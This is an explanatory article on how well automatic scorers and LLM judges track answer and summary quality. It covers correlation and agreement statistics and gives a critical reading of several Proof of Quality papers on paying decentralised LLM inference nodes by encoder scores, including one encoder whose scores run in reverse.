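# How well automatic scorers and LLM judges track the quality of answers and summaries

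## What automatic evaluators are and how they are checked against quality

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, produce answers and summaries far faster than people can grade them, so other programs do most of the grading. An *evaluator* is any program or model that gives an output a quality score or a verdict. The simplest evaluators count shared words. The most elaborate are LLMs, which are given the output and instructions for grading it. Developers use the scores to compare models, pick the best of several outputs, train new models and sometimes decide payments. These uses assume that the score tracks *ground truth*, the quality someone wants to measure, which is usually the judgment of human readers or factual correctness. Researchers test this assumption on a sample of outputs for which they have human ratings or known correct answers.

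### Four ways to score an answer

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example question "How many plant species are estimated to be in the Amazon region?" The accompanying text mentions tens of thousands of plants and, a little later, at least 40,000 plant species. The *reference*, a correct answer written in advance, is "40,000". One model answers "tens of thousands", which is vague but right. If a second model answered "fewer than 40,000", that answer would contradict the text.

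An *overlap metric* counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. Exact match, the strictest, gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, so both answers get 0. Token F1 balances the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference against the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. It gives 0 to "tens of thousands" and 0.5 to "fewer than 40,000", so the wrong answer scores higher because it contains the reference string. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, apply similar counts to longer texts and to sequences of words. Overlap metrics take almost no computation and anyone can recompute them by hand, but they count a synonym as a miss, and adding "not" to an answer barely changes its score.

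A *bi-encoder* is a neural network that turns each text, separately, into a vector (a long list of numbers). The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The two-number vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 4/5 = 0.8. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, built a model of this type mainly for speed. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs of a network that needs both sentences at once, but only 10,000 runs of one that encodes each sentence alone. Encoding sentences separately also helps in grading, since a developer can encode the references once and reuse the vectors for every model under test. The drawback is that the network never compares the words of the answer directly with those of the reference. "Fewer than 40,000" and "40,000"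 share their most distinctive token, and the contradiction affects the score only if the words "fewer than" change the whole vector enough.

A *cross-encoder* joins both texts with a separator and runs them through the network together, and a final layer outputs one number for the pair. There are no vectors to store, so every new pair needs a fresh run, but the network can relate "tens of thousands" to "40,000" word by word. The cross-encoder of Risch and colleagues gives this pair 0.55, close to the human judgment of 0.50, while exact match and token F1 both give 0.

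An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted with the question, the answer, perhaps the reference, a criterion and a scale. A program extracts the score or verdict from the model's text reply. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses the three usual formats: a yes-or-no label (is this summary consistent with its article?), a rating from 1 to 5 on each of several criteria, such as coherence or fluency, and a choice between two outputs, with ties allowed. For the Amazon question, the judge might have to reply "correct" or "incorrect" depending on whether the answer agrees with the reference. A good judge should then pass the first answer and fail the second. But the verdict depends partly on the prompt, and if the prompt also requires a specific figure, the first answer fails too, because "tens of thousands" is not specific.

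Judges also differ from the other evaluators in the form of their scores. An encoder gives each output a decimal score, so ties are rare. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LLM judge typically gives whole numbers on a short scale, so large groups of outputs get the same score. Averaging the scores from several sampled replies gives finer steps.

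### What developers train encoders to predict

An encoder's score depends on what it was trained to predict, which is seldom quality. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the catalogue of a software library for encoders, groups its cross-encoders by training data. One group predicts *similarity*, from sentence pairs that people labelled for closeness of meaning. A second predicts *search relevance*, from real Bing queries and the passages that answer them. A third predicts *entailment*, meaning whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Other models detect duplicate questions, and they score "How to learn Java?" and "How to learn Python?" as a poor match, although most people would call them similar.

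Sentence Transformers' *MS MARCO* documentation page illustrates the gap between relevance and correctness. It lists a relevance model's raw scores for the query "How many people live in Berlin?" A passage with the number of registered inhabitants, 3,520,031, gets 8.61. A passage on the number of Muslims in the city gets 8.24, and one on the number of births in 2014 gets 7.60. The population of Paris gets −4.24. These scores are sensible for a search engine, since the first three passages all concern Berlin and contain a count of people. They would be very poor grades, because two passages that don't answer the question score almost as high as the one that does. Many users also convert raw scores to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the correct passage 0.9998 and the one about births 0.9995.

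Similarity and entailment fall short in other ways. A sentence with one wrong digit is false but still very similar to the reference. In the library's own example, "A man is eating pizza" entails "A man eats something", but the second sentence would be a poor summary of a story about pizza. All three targets are somewhat related to quality, so an encoder may track quality well on a given task, but this has to be measured on that task.

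Evaluators also differ in whether they use a reference. Overlap metrics need one, and so do similarity encoders that compare an answer with the right answer. A relevance encoder needs only the question and the answer, while an LLM judge can work with or without a reference. With a reference, the evaluator compares the two texts and needs no knowledge of the subject, but it will mark down correct answers that the reference doesn't cover. When a dataset has several references for a question, the usual remedy is to score the answer against each and keep the highest score. Without a reference, the evaluator depends on what it learned in training or on a source text in the prompt, and a fluent wrong answer is more likely to pass. Summaries can be compared with a human-written summary, the source document, or both.

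### Correlation and agreement

For numerical scores, the standard check is a correlation coefficient between the scores and the human ratings. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relation. A negative value is an *inversion*: better outputs get lower scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation comes to a straight line. For scores $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

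$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient replaces the values by their ranks. Without ties, and with $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of output $i$ among $n$ outputs, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the share of all output pairs that the scores and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. A variant, τ_b, adjusts the denominator of these shares for ties, which matters for judges with short scales.

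Values from different correlation coefficients are not comparable, even on the same data. For example, suppose four answers have human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and automatic scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Spearman and Kendall both give 1 because the order is perfect, but Pearson gives 0.90 because the last score is too high to fall on a straight line with the others. If the first two scores are swapped, Spearman drops to 0.80. Kendall drops to 0.67, because five pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order.

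Researchers disagree on whether to use Pearson or Spearman correlation. Reimers and Gurevych consider Pearson badly suited to sentence similarity and report Spearman. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, recommends reporting both because the difference between them is informative. Pearson gives more weight to values at the ends of the scale, while Spearman gives more weight to small differences in the crowded middle. If Pearson is clearly higher, the agreement comes largely from the extreme cases.

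None of the three depends on the level of the scores. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the human raters do on a ten-point scale still has a correlation of 1 with their ratings. The ranking is unaffected, but anyone who accepts all answers above a fixed mark can end up accepting answers that the human raters scored below it.

When the verdicts are labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", the obvious measure is the share of cases in which judge and human agree. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

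$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the human agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. If both call half of the answers correct, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

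The correction for chance agreement is larger when one label is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example where both raters use one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.05. If a human labelled 95% of answers "correct", a program that gave every answer that label would agree with the human 95% of the time and have a kappa of exactly 0. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Kappa combines two kinds of error in one number, so some analyses instead report sensitivity (the share of correct answers that a judge labels correctly) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers that it labels correctly).

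When there are no human ratings, researchers sometimes compare the scores with a *ground-truth proxy*, a computed stand-in such as word overlap with a reference. The calculation is the same, but the result shows only how closely one automatic score follows another. The example of "fewer than 40,000" suggests that this can be a poor guide to correctness.

### Which outputs enter the correlation

A correlation also depends on how the analyst groups the outputs. For example, six outputs could form two groups of three, each from a different task or a different system.

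| Outputs | Quality | Score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Group B | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 |
| A and B together | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 2, 1, 9, 8, 7 | +0.86 |

Within each group the evaluator ranks the outputs in exactly the reverse order of quality, so someone who used it to choose the best output in group A would always get the worst one. Over all six outputs, though, the Pearson correlation is strongly positive, at about 0.86, because group B is better than group A and also scores higher, and that large difference outweighs the small ones within the groups. (Both means are 5, and Pearson's formula gives 50/58.) The rank coefficients are lower but also positive, at 0.54 for Spearman and 0.20 for Kendall.

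Hence the distinction between three figures. An *item-level correlation* runs across individual outputs. A *system-level correlation* first averages the scores and the quality of each system over all its outputs, and then correlates the averages. A *pooled correlation* is a single coefficient over outputs from several tasks or systems mixed together, like the bottom row of the table. If A and B are systems, their average scores of 2 and 8 match their average quality exactly, so the evaluator ranks the systems correctly while failing on every choice within them. (With only two systems the system-level correlation can only be +1 or −1, so a real check needs more of them.)

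The relevant correlation depends on how the evaluator will be used. System-level correlation is the relevant one for deciding which of ten models is best on average, and errors on single outputs may average out. When the task is to choose among several answers to one question, only the correlation among answers to the same question helps. A pooled correlation suits neither purpose well, because it mixes the ability to tell good outputs from bad with the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

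The names are not standard. Gao and colleagues call the pooled version "global" and separate two ways of averaging within groups. Their "input level" compares different systems on the same input, and their "item level" compares one system's outputs on different inputs, which is a narrower sense of "item level" than the one used here. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) computes its summary-level correlation within each source document, and notes that other researchers use the same name for a version without the grouping. Two papers can therefore report a "summary-level correlation" for the same evaluator but measure different things.

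### Narrow ranges and noisy ratings

Even with the right grouping, a good evaluator can have a low correlation with quality if the outputs differ little in quality, a problem called *restriction of range*. Suppose an evaluator's score equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 1²) = 0.89. If the quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45, even though the errors are just as large.

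This comes up constantly with strong models, because most of their outputs are good. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, suggest that summaries within any narrow band of scores are hard to rank because they resemble one another. Conversely, a researcher who deliberately picks some terrible, some middling and some excellent outputs will see a higher correlation than ordinary use would give. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) drew its sample for human rating from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and warns that the extra spread raises its agreement figures.

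Noise in the human ratings lowers correlations as well. Two people who rate the same summary often disagree, and one person may give it a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday. Statisticians call the effect *attenuation*. If the errors on the two sides are random and independent of each other, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{scores}} \times R_{\text{humans}}}$$

where each $R$ is the repeatability of one set of numbers: the share of its variance that would come back if one measured again, as opposed to random error. With a repeatability of 0.95 for the scores and 0.6 for the human ratings, the square root is 0.755. An observed correlation of 0.50 then implies a true one of 0.50/0.755, or about 0.66. The same numbers put a ceiling on what anyone could observe. An evaluator whose underlying signal matched human opinion perfectly would still show a correlation of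 only about 0.75 on these data. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) computes its ceiling in just this way, from the reliability of its human ratings and that of its model's predictions.

Researchers often estimate how repeatable human ratings are by randomly splitting the raters into two halves, averaging each half's ratings, and correlating the averages. This correlation, r, underestimates the repeatability of the full group's ratings because averages over more people are more stable. Researchers correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If the two halves correlate at 0.43, the estimated repeatability of the full set is 0.60.

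The corrected correlation estimates how well the evaluator would track human opinion if all random noise disappeared. Someone who has to use the evaluator as it is cannot remove the noise in its scores, so they should correct only for noise in the human ratings, which gives 0.50/√0.6 = 0.65. The choice of correction makes little difference when the evaluator's repeatability is 0.95, but a large one when its scores are erratic. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, adds that the correction does not improve the measurements, that corrected and uncorrected correlations are not comparable, and that a corrected value above 1 is a sign that the errors were not random.

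That last condition is the weak point of the method when the evaluator is an LLM judge. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020), a paper on biological measurements, shows that independent errors pull a correlation towards zero, while errors common to both measurements can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose the human raters and the judge both give long answers an extra point regardless of content. Their scores will then agree partly because of length, and the correction would enlarge this agreement as if it were about quality. Collecting more outputs does not help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, accordingly presents its ceiling as dependent on assumptions and cautions against reading it as a limit on every correlation between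 judges and people.

### Repeatability and validity

*Repeatability* is how often an evaluator gives the same verdict when someone runs it again on the same output. For numerical scores, it can be measured by the correlation between two runs. *Validity* is how well the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Low repeatability limits validity, as the attenuation formula implies, because a score that is mostly noise cannot correlate highly with anything. But high repeatability does not guarantee high validity. In normal use, an overlap metric or an encoder gives the same number for the same texts every time, whether they give the births in Berlin or the population of Berlin.

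Reliability is easier to mistake for validity in LLM judges, because their replies can vary and a stable one looks trustworthy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe the extreme case of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first in the prompt. This judge would return the same verdicts on the same prompts in a hundred runs, whatever the answers said, so repeating the run cannot expose the fault. Swapping the two answers does expose it, because the judge then prefers the other answer.

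In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people. They first check whether its ratings hold steady when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as a typing error, an extra line break or a synonym. They then compare ratings with those of people only for the judges that pass. This order makes sense because an unstable judge could disagree with people due to its instability alone. The first step also takes much less work because it needs no human ratings, which may be part of why repeatability is so often used as a substitute for validity.

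## Five small encoders that scored answers and summaries, one of them in reverse

Encoders give the same score on every run, so only their validity is left to check. This check matters most when money depends on the score, as it does in a decentralised network for running language models. A user sends a question, a stranger's computer answers it, and the network pays the computer's owner. A dishonest owner could run a cheaper model than promised or send back random text. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computer ran the right model, but they are far too slow for models with billions of parameters. *Proof of Quality* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes paying for the quality of the output instead of verifying the computation. Several other computers each score the answer with a small encoder, and the average score sets the payment.

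Such a network works only if better work gets higher scores. Researchers at the company DGrid AI examined this in four papers between December 2025 and June 2026. By their measure of quality, one of the five encoders gave better answers lower scores.

### Two thousand outputs and five encoders

*Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, December 2025) compared three encoders. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the comparison with five. The inputs were 200 questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a short stretch of a Wikipedia paragraph, and 200 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, whose human-written highlights serve as reference summaries. Five open models responded to each input: TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2 (1.5),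 Gemma 2 (2), Llama 3.2 (3) and Phi-3-mini (3.8). They produced 1,000 answers and 1,000 summaries.

Tian and colleagues used token F1 against the reference, multiplied by ten, as a proxy for ground truth. No human rated these outputs. In January each encoder scored the pair of reference and output, and the researchers rescaled each encoder's scores to run from 0 to 10. The table gives the Pearson correlations between these scores and F1.

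| Encoder | Type | Trained to predict | Questions | Summaries | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-MiniLM | bi-encoder | similarity | 0.877 | 0.576 | 0.737 |
| STS-Paraphrase | bi-encoder | similarity | 0.872 | 0.519 | 0.754 |
| STS-DistilRoBERTa | bi-encoder | similarity | 0.863 | 0.433 | 0.733 |
| CE-MiniLM | cross-encoder | search relevance | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.392 |
| CE-DeBERTa | cross-encoder | entailment | −0.635 | 0.071 | −0.487 |

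Chance can't explain the −0.635. In a sample of 1,000 independent outputs, a score unrelated to F1 would nearly always have a correlation within about 0.06 of zero. Five models answered each question, so the outputs are not fully independent, but that changes little here. The reversed encoder's scores carry more information about F1 on questions than CE-MiniLM's do, and subtracting them from 10 would give a correlation of +0.635. Reversing the scores would not help with summaries, and the pooled correlation of −0.487 hides this difference between the tasks.

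### What token F1 rewards

Before asking why CE-DeBERTa disagrees with F1, it is worth asking what agreement with F1 means. If an output has n tokens, the reference has m, and they share s, then the precision is s/n, the recall is s/m, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{s}{n} \cdot \frac{s}{m}}{\frac{s}{n}+\frac{s}{m}} = \frac{2s}{n+m}$$

When an output contains the whole reference, s = m and the F1 is 2m/(n + m), which falls as the output gets longer. Suppose the question is which team won Super Bowl 50 and the reference is "Denver Broncos". The correct answer "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50" has six tokens after SQuAD's scoring rules drop the article, so its F1 is 4/8 = 0.5. The wrong answer "Denver Nuggets" also gets 0.5. A correct answer of 20 tokens that contains the reference gets 0.18, and one of 100 tokens gets 0.04.

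Reference summaries run to several sentences, so an extra clause lowers F1 only slightly. But two good summaries of the same article can share few words, so F1 can underrate a good one. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for summaries but consider F1 appropriate for question answering. That seems too generous for answers from chat models, which tend to reply in full sentences.

The December experiment offers some evidence on how much this matters, because Tian and colleagues also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, score up to 30 outputs per model and task from 0 to 10. The judge saw the input, the reference and the output.

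| Model | Average F1 (0–10) | Average GPT mark (0–10) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | just above 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 | just above 5.3 | 8.7 | 1.11 |
| TinyLlama | 2.1 | 7.4 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2 | below 1.7 | 7.6 to 8.6 | 2.32 |
| Phi-3-mini | below 1.7 | 7.6 to 8.6 | 2.41 |

Llama 3.2's F1 is more than three times Phi-3-mini's, but their GPT marks differ by at most 1.4 points. TinyLlama ranks third by F1 and last by the GPT marks. Tian and colleagues describe Qwen2 and Phi-3-mini as low in quality and high in cost, but the times in the last column suggest that these models may have written longer answers. Qwen2 has half as many parameters as Llama 3.2 but took more than twice as long on the same graphics card. Models write one token at a time, so slow responses are often long, and long answers get a very low F1 even when they are correct. Inefficient code could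 also make a model slow. Counting the tokens in each output would show whether the slower models wrote longer answers.

The GPT marks are not ground truth either, since LLM judges can favour long answers, which would inflate the marks of these two models in particular. But the two models' F1 scores and GPT marks differ so widely that at least one set must be badly wrong, and the way F1 is calculated gives a definite reason to suspect the F1 scores.

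This also affects how to read the bi-encoders' high correlations. In December, STS-DistilRoBERTa's correlation over the two tasks averaged 0.66 with F1 but only 0.29 with the GPT marks. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested a bi-encoder on 100 SQuAD questions (they call it a cross-encoder, but the model they link is a bi-encoder). It compared each answer with the question rather than a reference answer. Its scores' correlations with GPT-4's marks ranged from −0.06 to 0.35 across the five language models whose answers it scored. With 100 answers per model, the three lowest are indistinguishable from zero.

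Part of the drop occurs because the GPT marks cluster near the top of the scale, which lowers any correlation, and because Zhang and colleagues' encoder worked without a reference. Another part probably comes from an error that F1 and the bi-encoders share. Both compare the output with the same two or three words, and extra words lower both scores whether or not the answer is right. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.88 therefore show that the bi-encoders' scores closely track word overlap on these questions, but how closely they track correctness is unknown.

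### Why an entailment model might score backwards

In December Tian and colleagues attributed the cross-encoders' poor results at least partly to architecture. Their design can't support this, because all the bi-encoders were trained on similarity and neither cross-encoder was. Risch and colleagues trained both architectures on similarity and tested them on pairs of SQuAD answers that people had judged. Where the two answers shared at least one word, the cross-encoder, which reads both texts together, reached a correlation of 0.75 with the human labels, compared with 0.69 for the bi-encoder and 0.60 for F1.

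Training is a more likely explanation. In March, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* that an entailment-style score, which they call alignment, had a correlation with F1 of −0.571 on questions and +0.102 on summaries. They suggest that entailment models may not transfer to this use, especially when the proxy rewards a different notion of correctness. The March paper's similarity score has the same correlations, to three decimals, as STS-DistilRoBERTa in January, so the data are almost certainly the same and this is hardly an independent replication.

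That is plausible, but a model that learned the wrong task should produce a weak correlation, so a strong negative one needs a further cause. The details of entailment help explain it. In Sentence Transformers' documentation page *Natural Language Inference*, the first text of each pair is the premise, the second is the hypothesis, and "neutral" means neither entailment nor contradiction. The order matters because "some men are playing soccer" entails "some men are playing a sport", but the reverse does not hold. The next table shows which label each answer to the Super Bowl question should get in either order, if "Denver Broncos" is read as short for a full statement.

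| Output | F1 | Reference as premise | Output as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 1 | entailment | entailment |
| The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50 | 0.5 | neutral | entailment |
| The Carolina Panthers won Super Bowl 50 | 0 | contradiction | contradiction |

Tian and colleagues are inconsistent about the order of premise and hypothesis. In December they write that CE-DeBERTa estimates whether the candidate answer entails the reference, which requires the candidate as premise, but they describe the pairs as reference first. This inconsistency can't explain the inversion. In the table, the exact copy gets "entailment" in both orders and the wrong answer gets it in neither, so the entailment score should rise with F1 either way. The order only affects correct answers with extra words.

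Output length could explain the negative correlation with F1. The model learned from whole sentences, so it may handle bare names poorly. If it gave long outputs higher entailment scores than exact copies of the reference, its scores would tend to fall as F1 rose, because F1 penalizes length. The effect would be weaker on summaries, where reference and output have similar lengths, and this fits the correlation of 0.071 there. Surface form does affect F1. In March, Tian and colleagues included a "structure" score that checks length, format and repetition without comparing meaning, and it correlated with F1 at 0.466 over all outputs, higher than CE-MiniLM did.

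The size of the inversion is harder to explain this way. If length were the only link between the encoder's score and F1, and the relations were linear, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with length. A value of −0.635 would require a correlation with length of about +0.8 for the score and about −0.8 for F1. Both are very strong correlations, but they are possible because the January correlations mix five models, two of which may have written long answers almost every time. Correlations within each model, or among outputs of fewer than ten tokens, would show how much of the inversion remains when length varies less.

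The reversal may also have a more mundane explanation, because a program written for encoders with one output could easily take the first of the entailment model's three scores, which is the score for contradiction. According to the Hugging Face model card for *nli-deberta-v3-large*, that model returns its scores for each pair in the order contradiction, entailment, neutral. The example code from Sentence Transformers uses the same order for the base version, and the catalogue lists the small version, which matches the December description, in the same group. Tian and colleagues describe a single raw similarity score for each pair and don't mention choosing among three.

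Nothing in the papers confirms this hypothesis, but it fits both figures. On questions, an exact copy of the reference should get the lowest contradiction score and a wrong answer the highest, which would produce a strong negative correlation with F1. On summaries, few outputs copy the reference or contradict it outright, so the score would correlate only weakly with F1. Taking the neutral score by mistake could have a similar effect, since copies would score low on that too.

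Rerunning CE-DeBERTa on all 1,000 answers would settle the question and take about six seconds, based on the 5.9 milliseconds per pair it needed in December. If the original scores came from the wrong column, the first column should reproduce the −0.635 correlation with F1, and the entailment column should correlate positively. If the entailment column itself correlates at −0.635, the cause is length or training. Of the explanations considered here, the wrong column seems the most likely, because it requires only one ordinary programming mistake and would produce a strong inversion without any extreme assumption about length.

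### A relevance model that changed sign

CE-MiniLM's correlation with F1, averaged over the two tasks, was −0.24 in the December paper and +0.42 in the January paper. The pooled correlation in January was +0.39. The other two encoders that appear in both papers help to narrow down the cause of the change.

| Encoder | December, average of tasks | January, average of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| STS-DistilRoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.65 |
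| CE-MiniLM | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| CE-DeBERTa | −0.04 | −0.28 |

In January, Tian and colleagues rescaled each encoder's scores over all 2,000 outputs, while one passage of the December paper describes rescaling them within each task. This difference cannot affect the averages in the table. Replacing every score x by ax + b, with a positive a, multiplies the numerator and denominator of Pearson's formula by the same number, so the correlation within a task does not change. Rescaling by task can change only a correlation pooled across tasks.

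The outputs also differ, because in December the models sampled their words with some randomness and in January they always chose the most probable next token. But the quality of the outputs, measured by F1, barely changed. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 both averaged just above 5.3 in December, then 5.4 and 5.2 in January, and TinyLlama stayed at about 2.1. The bi-encoder's correlation hardly changed either, so whatever happened affected only the two cross-encoders.

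In December, one script ran both cross-encoders and another ran the bi-encoder. The December paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the evaluators' input: the prompt and the output in the system design, but the reference and the output in the experimental setup. If the cross-encoders received the prompt in December and the reference in January, their correlations would change and the bi-encoder's would not, which is the pattern in the table.

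A relevance model could well give negative correlations when it reads the prompt. "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50" looks more like a good search result than "Denver Broncos" does, because it repeats words from the question, but its F1 is half as high. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, June 2026) reported that a reference-free score for relevance to the query correlated with F1 at −0.364 on 300 test outputs. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and someone with the December code could check it quickly.

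Other details of the encoders change from paper to paper. In June, Tian and colleagues list both cross-encoders as entailment models, although CE-MiniLM was trained on search relevance. They also give CE-DeBERTa 184 million parameters, the size of the DeBERTa base model they train in the same paper, whereas the December paper called it a "small" version. These slips make it more plausible that a wrong column or a wrong input went unnoticed.

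### Judges that learned to mark without a reference

A working network has no reference answers, because users wouldn't pay for answers that already exist. For the June paper, Tian and colleagues therefore trained three small judges that read only the query and the output. The smallest, TextCNN, slides pattern detectors over groups of two to five neighbouring tokens and keeps each detector's highest value. The other two, MiniLM and DeBERTa, are cross-encoders. The team trained all three first on 45,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection scored by GPT-4, and then on 1,400 answers and summaries from the usual five models, which GPT-4o-mini had scored without seeing a reference. Training minimised the squared difference between the judge's score and the GPT score.

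The test set had 150 answers and 150 summaries. The table gives the correlations with F1 and their 95% confidence intervals, which come from randomly resampling the test outputs 2,000 times.

| Judge | Parameters | Questions | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | about 10 million | 0.545 [0.403, 0.673] | 0.119 [−0.041, 0.287] | 0.472 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.755 [0.650, 0.854] | 0.231 [0.044, 0.408] | 0.676 |
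| DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.830 [0.745, 0.902] | 0.199 [0.017, 0.370] | 0.747 |

DeBERTa's 0.830 on questions is another reason to doubt that cross-encoders are unsuited to grading. DeBERTa belongs to the same family as the encoder that scored in reverse and reads two texts together in the same way, yet it follows F1 closely after training on marks. TextCNN reached 0.545 even though it detects only short word patterns and can do little to check facts. A fair part of F1 on these questions must therefore be predictable from the form of the answer, perhaps from whether it is brief.

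Tian and colleagues conclude that DeBERTa does better than every encoder that uses a reference. The best of those on the test set, STS-DistilRoBERTa, had a pooled correlation of 0.647. They write that DeBERTa's confidence interval, [0.663, 0.816], does not overlap with STS-DistilRoBERTa's, [0.578, 0.711], but the two overlap between 0.663 and 0.711. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.039 and 0.034. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.100 would have a standard error of 0.052 and fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Since both models scored the same outputs, it would be better to resample the outputs many times and compute the difference between the two correlations each time. That may well show a significant advantage for DeBERTa. The paper's claim of "moderate evidence" that DeBERTa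 is at least as strong is reasonable, even though the argument for it is wrong.

The advantage also looks doubtful because Tian and colleagues compare DeBERTa's result on questions alone with pooled results on both tasks for the encoders that used a reference. They point out that the lower end of DeBERTa's interval on questions, 0.745, is above all of those pooled correlations. On questions alone, the three bi-encoders reached 0.863 to 0.877 in January, above DeBERTa's 0.830, and on summaries they reached 0.433 to 0.576, above its 0.199. The January values come from the full 2,000 outputs, on which the bi-encoders' pooled correlations were also higher (0.733 to 0.754) than on the June test set (0.629 to 0.647). That difference is too large to result from sampling the same outputs at random, and its cause is unclear. A table of all evaluators by task, on the same 300 outputs, would make the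 comparison fair.

The judges may also have learned something other than what the text describes. On the scale from 0 to 10, DeBERTa's scores differ from F1 by 1.2 points on average. F1 averages 3.15 over the whole dataset, so if the test set is similar, the judge's average score must lie between about 1.9 and 4.4, because the two averages can't differ by more than the average error. But in December GPT-4o-mini gave each of the five models an average mark of at least 7.4, and a judge that had learned to imitate such marks would score far above F1. GPT-4o-mini may have marked much more harshly in June, when it had no reference, or the labels or the error figure may not be what the text describes. If F1 were part of the training labels, the 0.830 would mostly show that a network can learn to predict word overlap.

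A smaller worry is that the test questions may also occur in the training data. The training, validation and test sets hold 1,400, 300 and 300 outputs, which add up to the 2,000 that five models produce from 400 inputs. If Tian and colleagues assigned each output to a set at random, about 99% of the test questions would also occur in training with another model's answer (each of the four other answers has a 70% chance of landing there, and 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992). The judge could then have learned the right answers to the test questions. Keeping all outputs for one input in the same set would prevent this.

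Tian and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on summaries, from 0.830 to 0.199, mainly to the proxy, because word overlap is a poor measure of a summary and even a good judge would disagree with it. Another possible explanation is that the judge is weak. Checking a summary means comparing several sentences with a whole article, which is much harder than checking a name against a paragraph, and the judge had only about half of the 1,400 marked examples to learn from. The bi-encoders' higher correlations on summaries don't show which explanation is right, because those encoders use the same reference as F1 and would agree with it to some extent even if F1 were a bad measure. A narrow range of F1 scores among the summaries may also have contributed to the drop.

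Tian and colleagues could test the judge without new data by correlating its scores with the marks that GPT-4o-mini, its teacher, has already given the 150 test summaries. If the judge can't reproduce those marks, it is weak at scoring summaries, whatever the faults of F1. If it can, people would still need to check whether the teacher's marks are any good.

Having several people rate each of the 150 summaries would test the paper's explanation. If their ratings agreed with the judge and hardly at all with F1, the explanation would be right. If the reverse held, the problem would be the judge. If both correlations were low, neither score should set a payment. The sample is large enough for a first answer, since the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.08 with 150 summaries, small enough to tell 0.2 from 0.6. Rating the 150 answers as well would show whether the 0.830 reflects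 correctness or brevity, and rerunning CE-DeBERTa on them would show whether it puts right answers below wrong ones or only long answers above short ones.

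## What happened when a network combined those scores and paid by them

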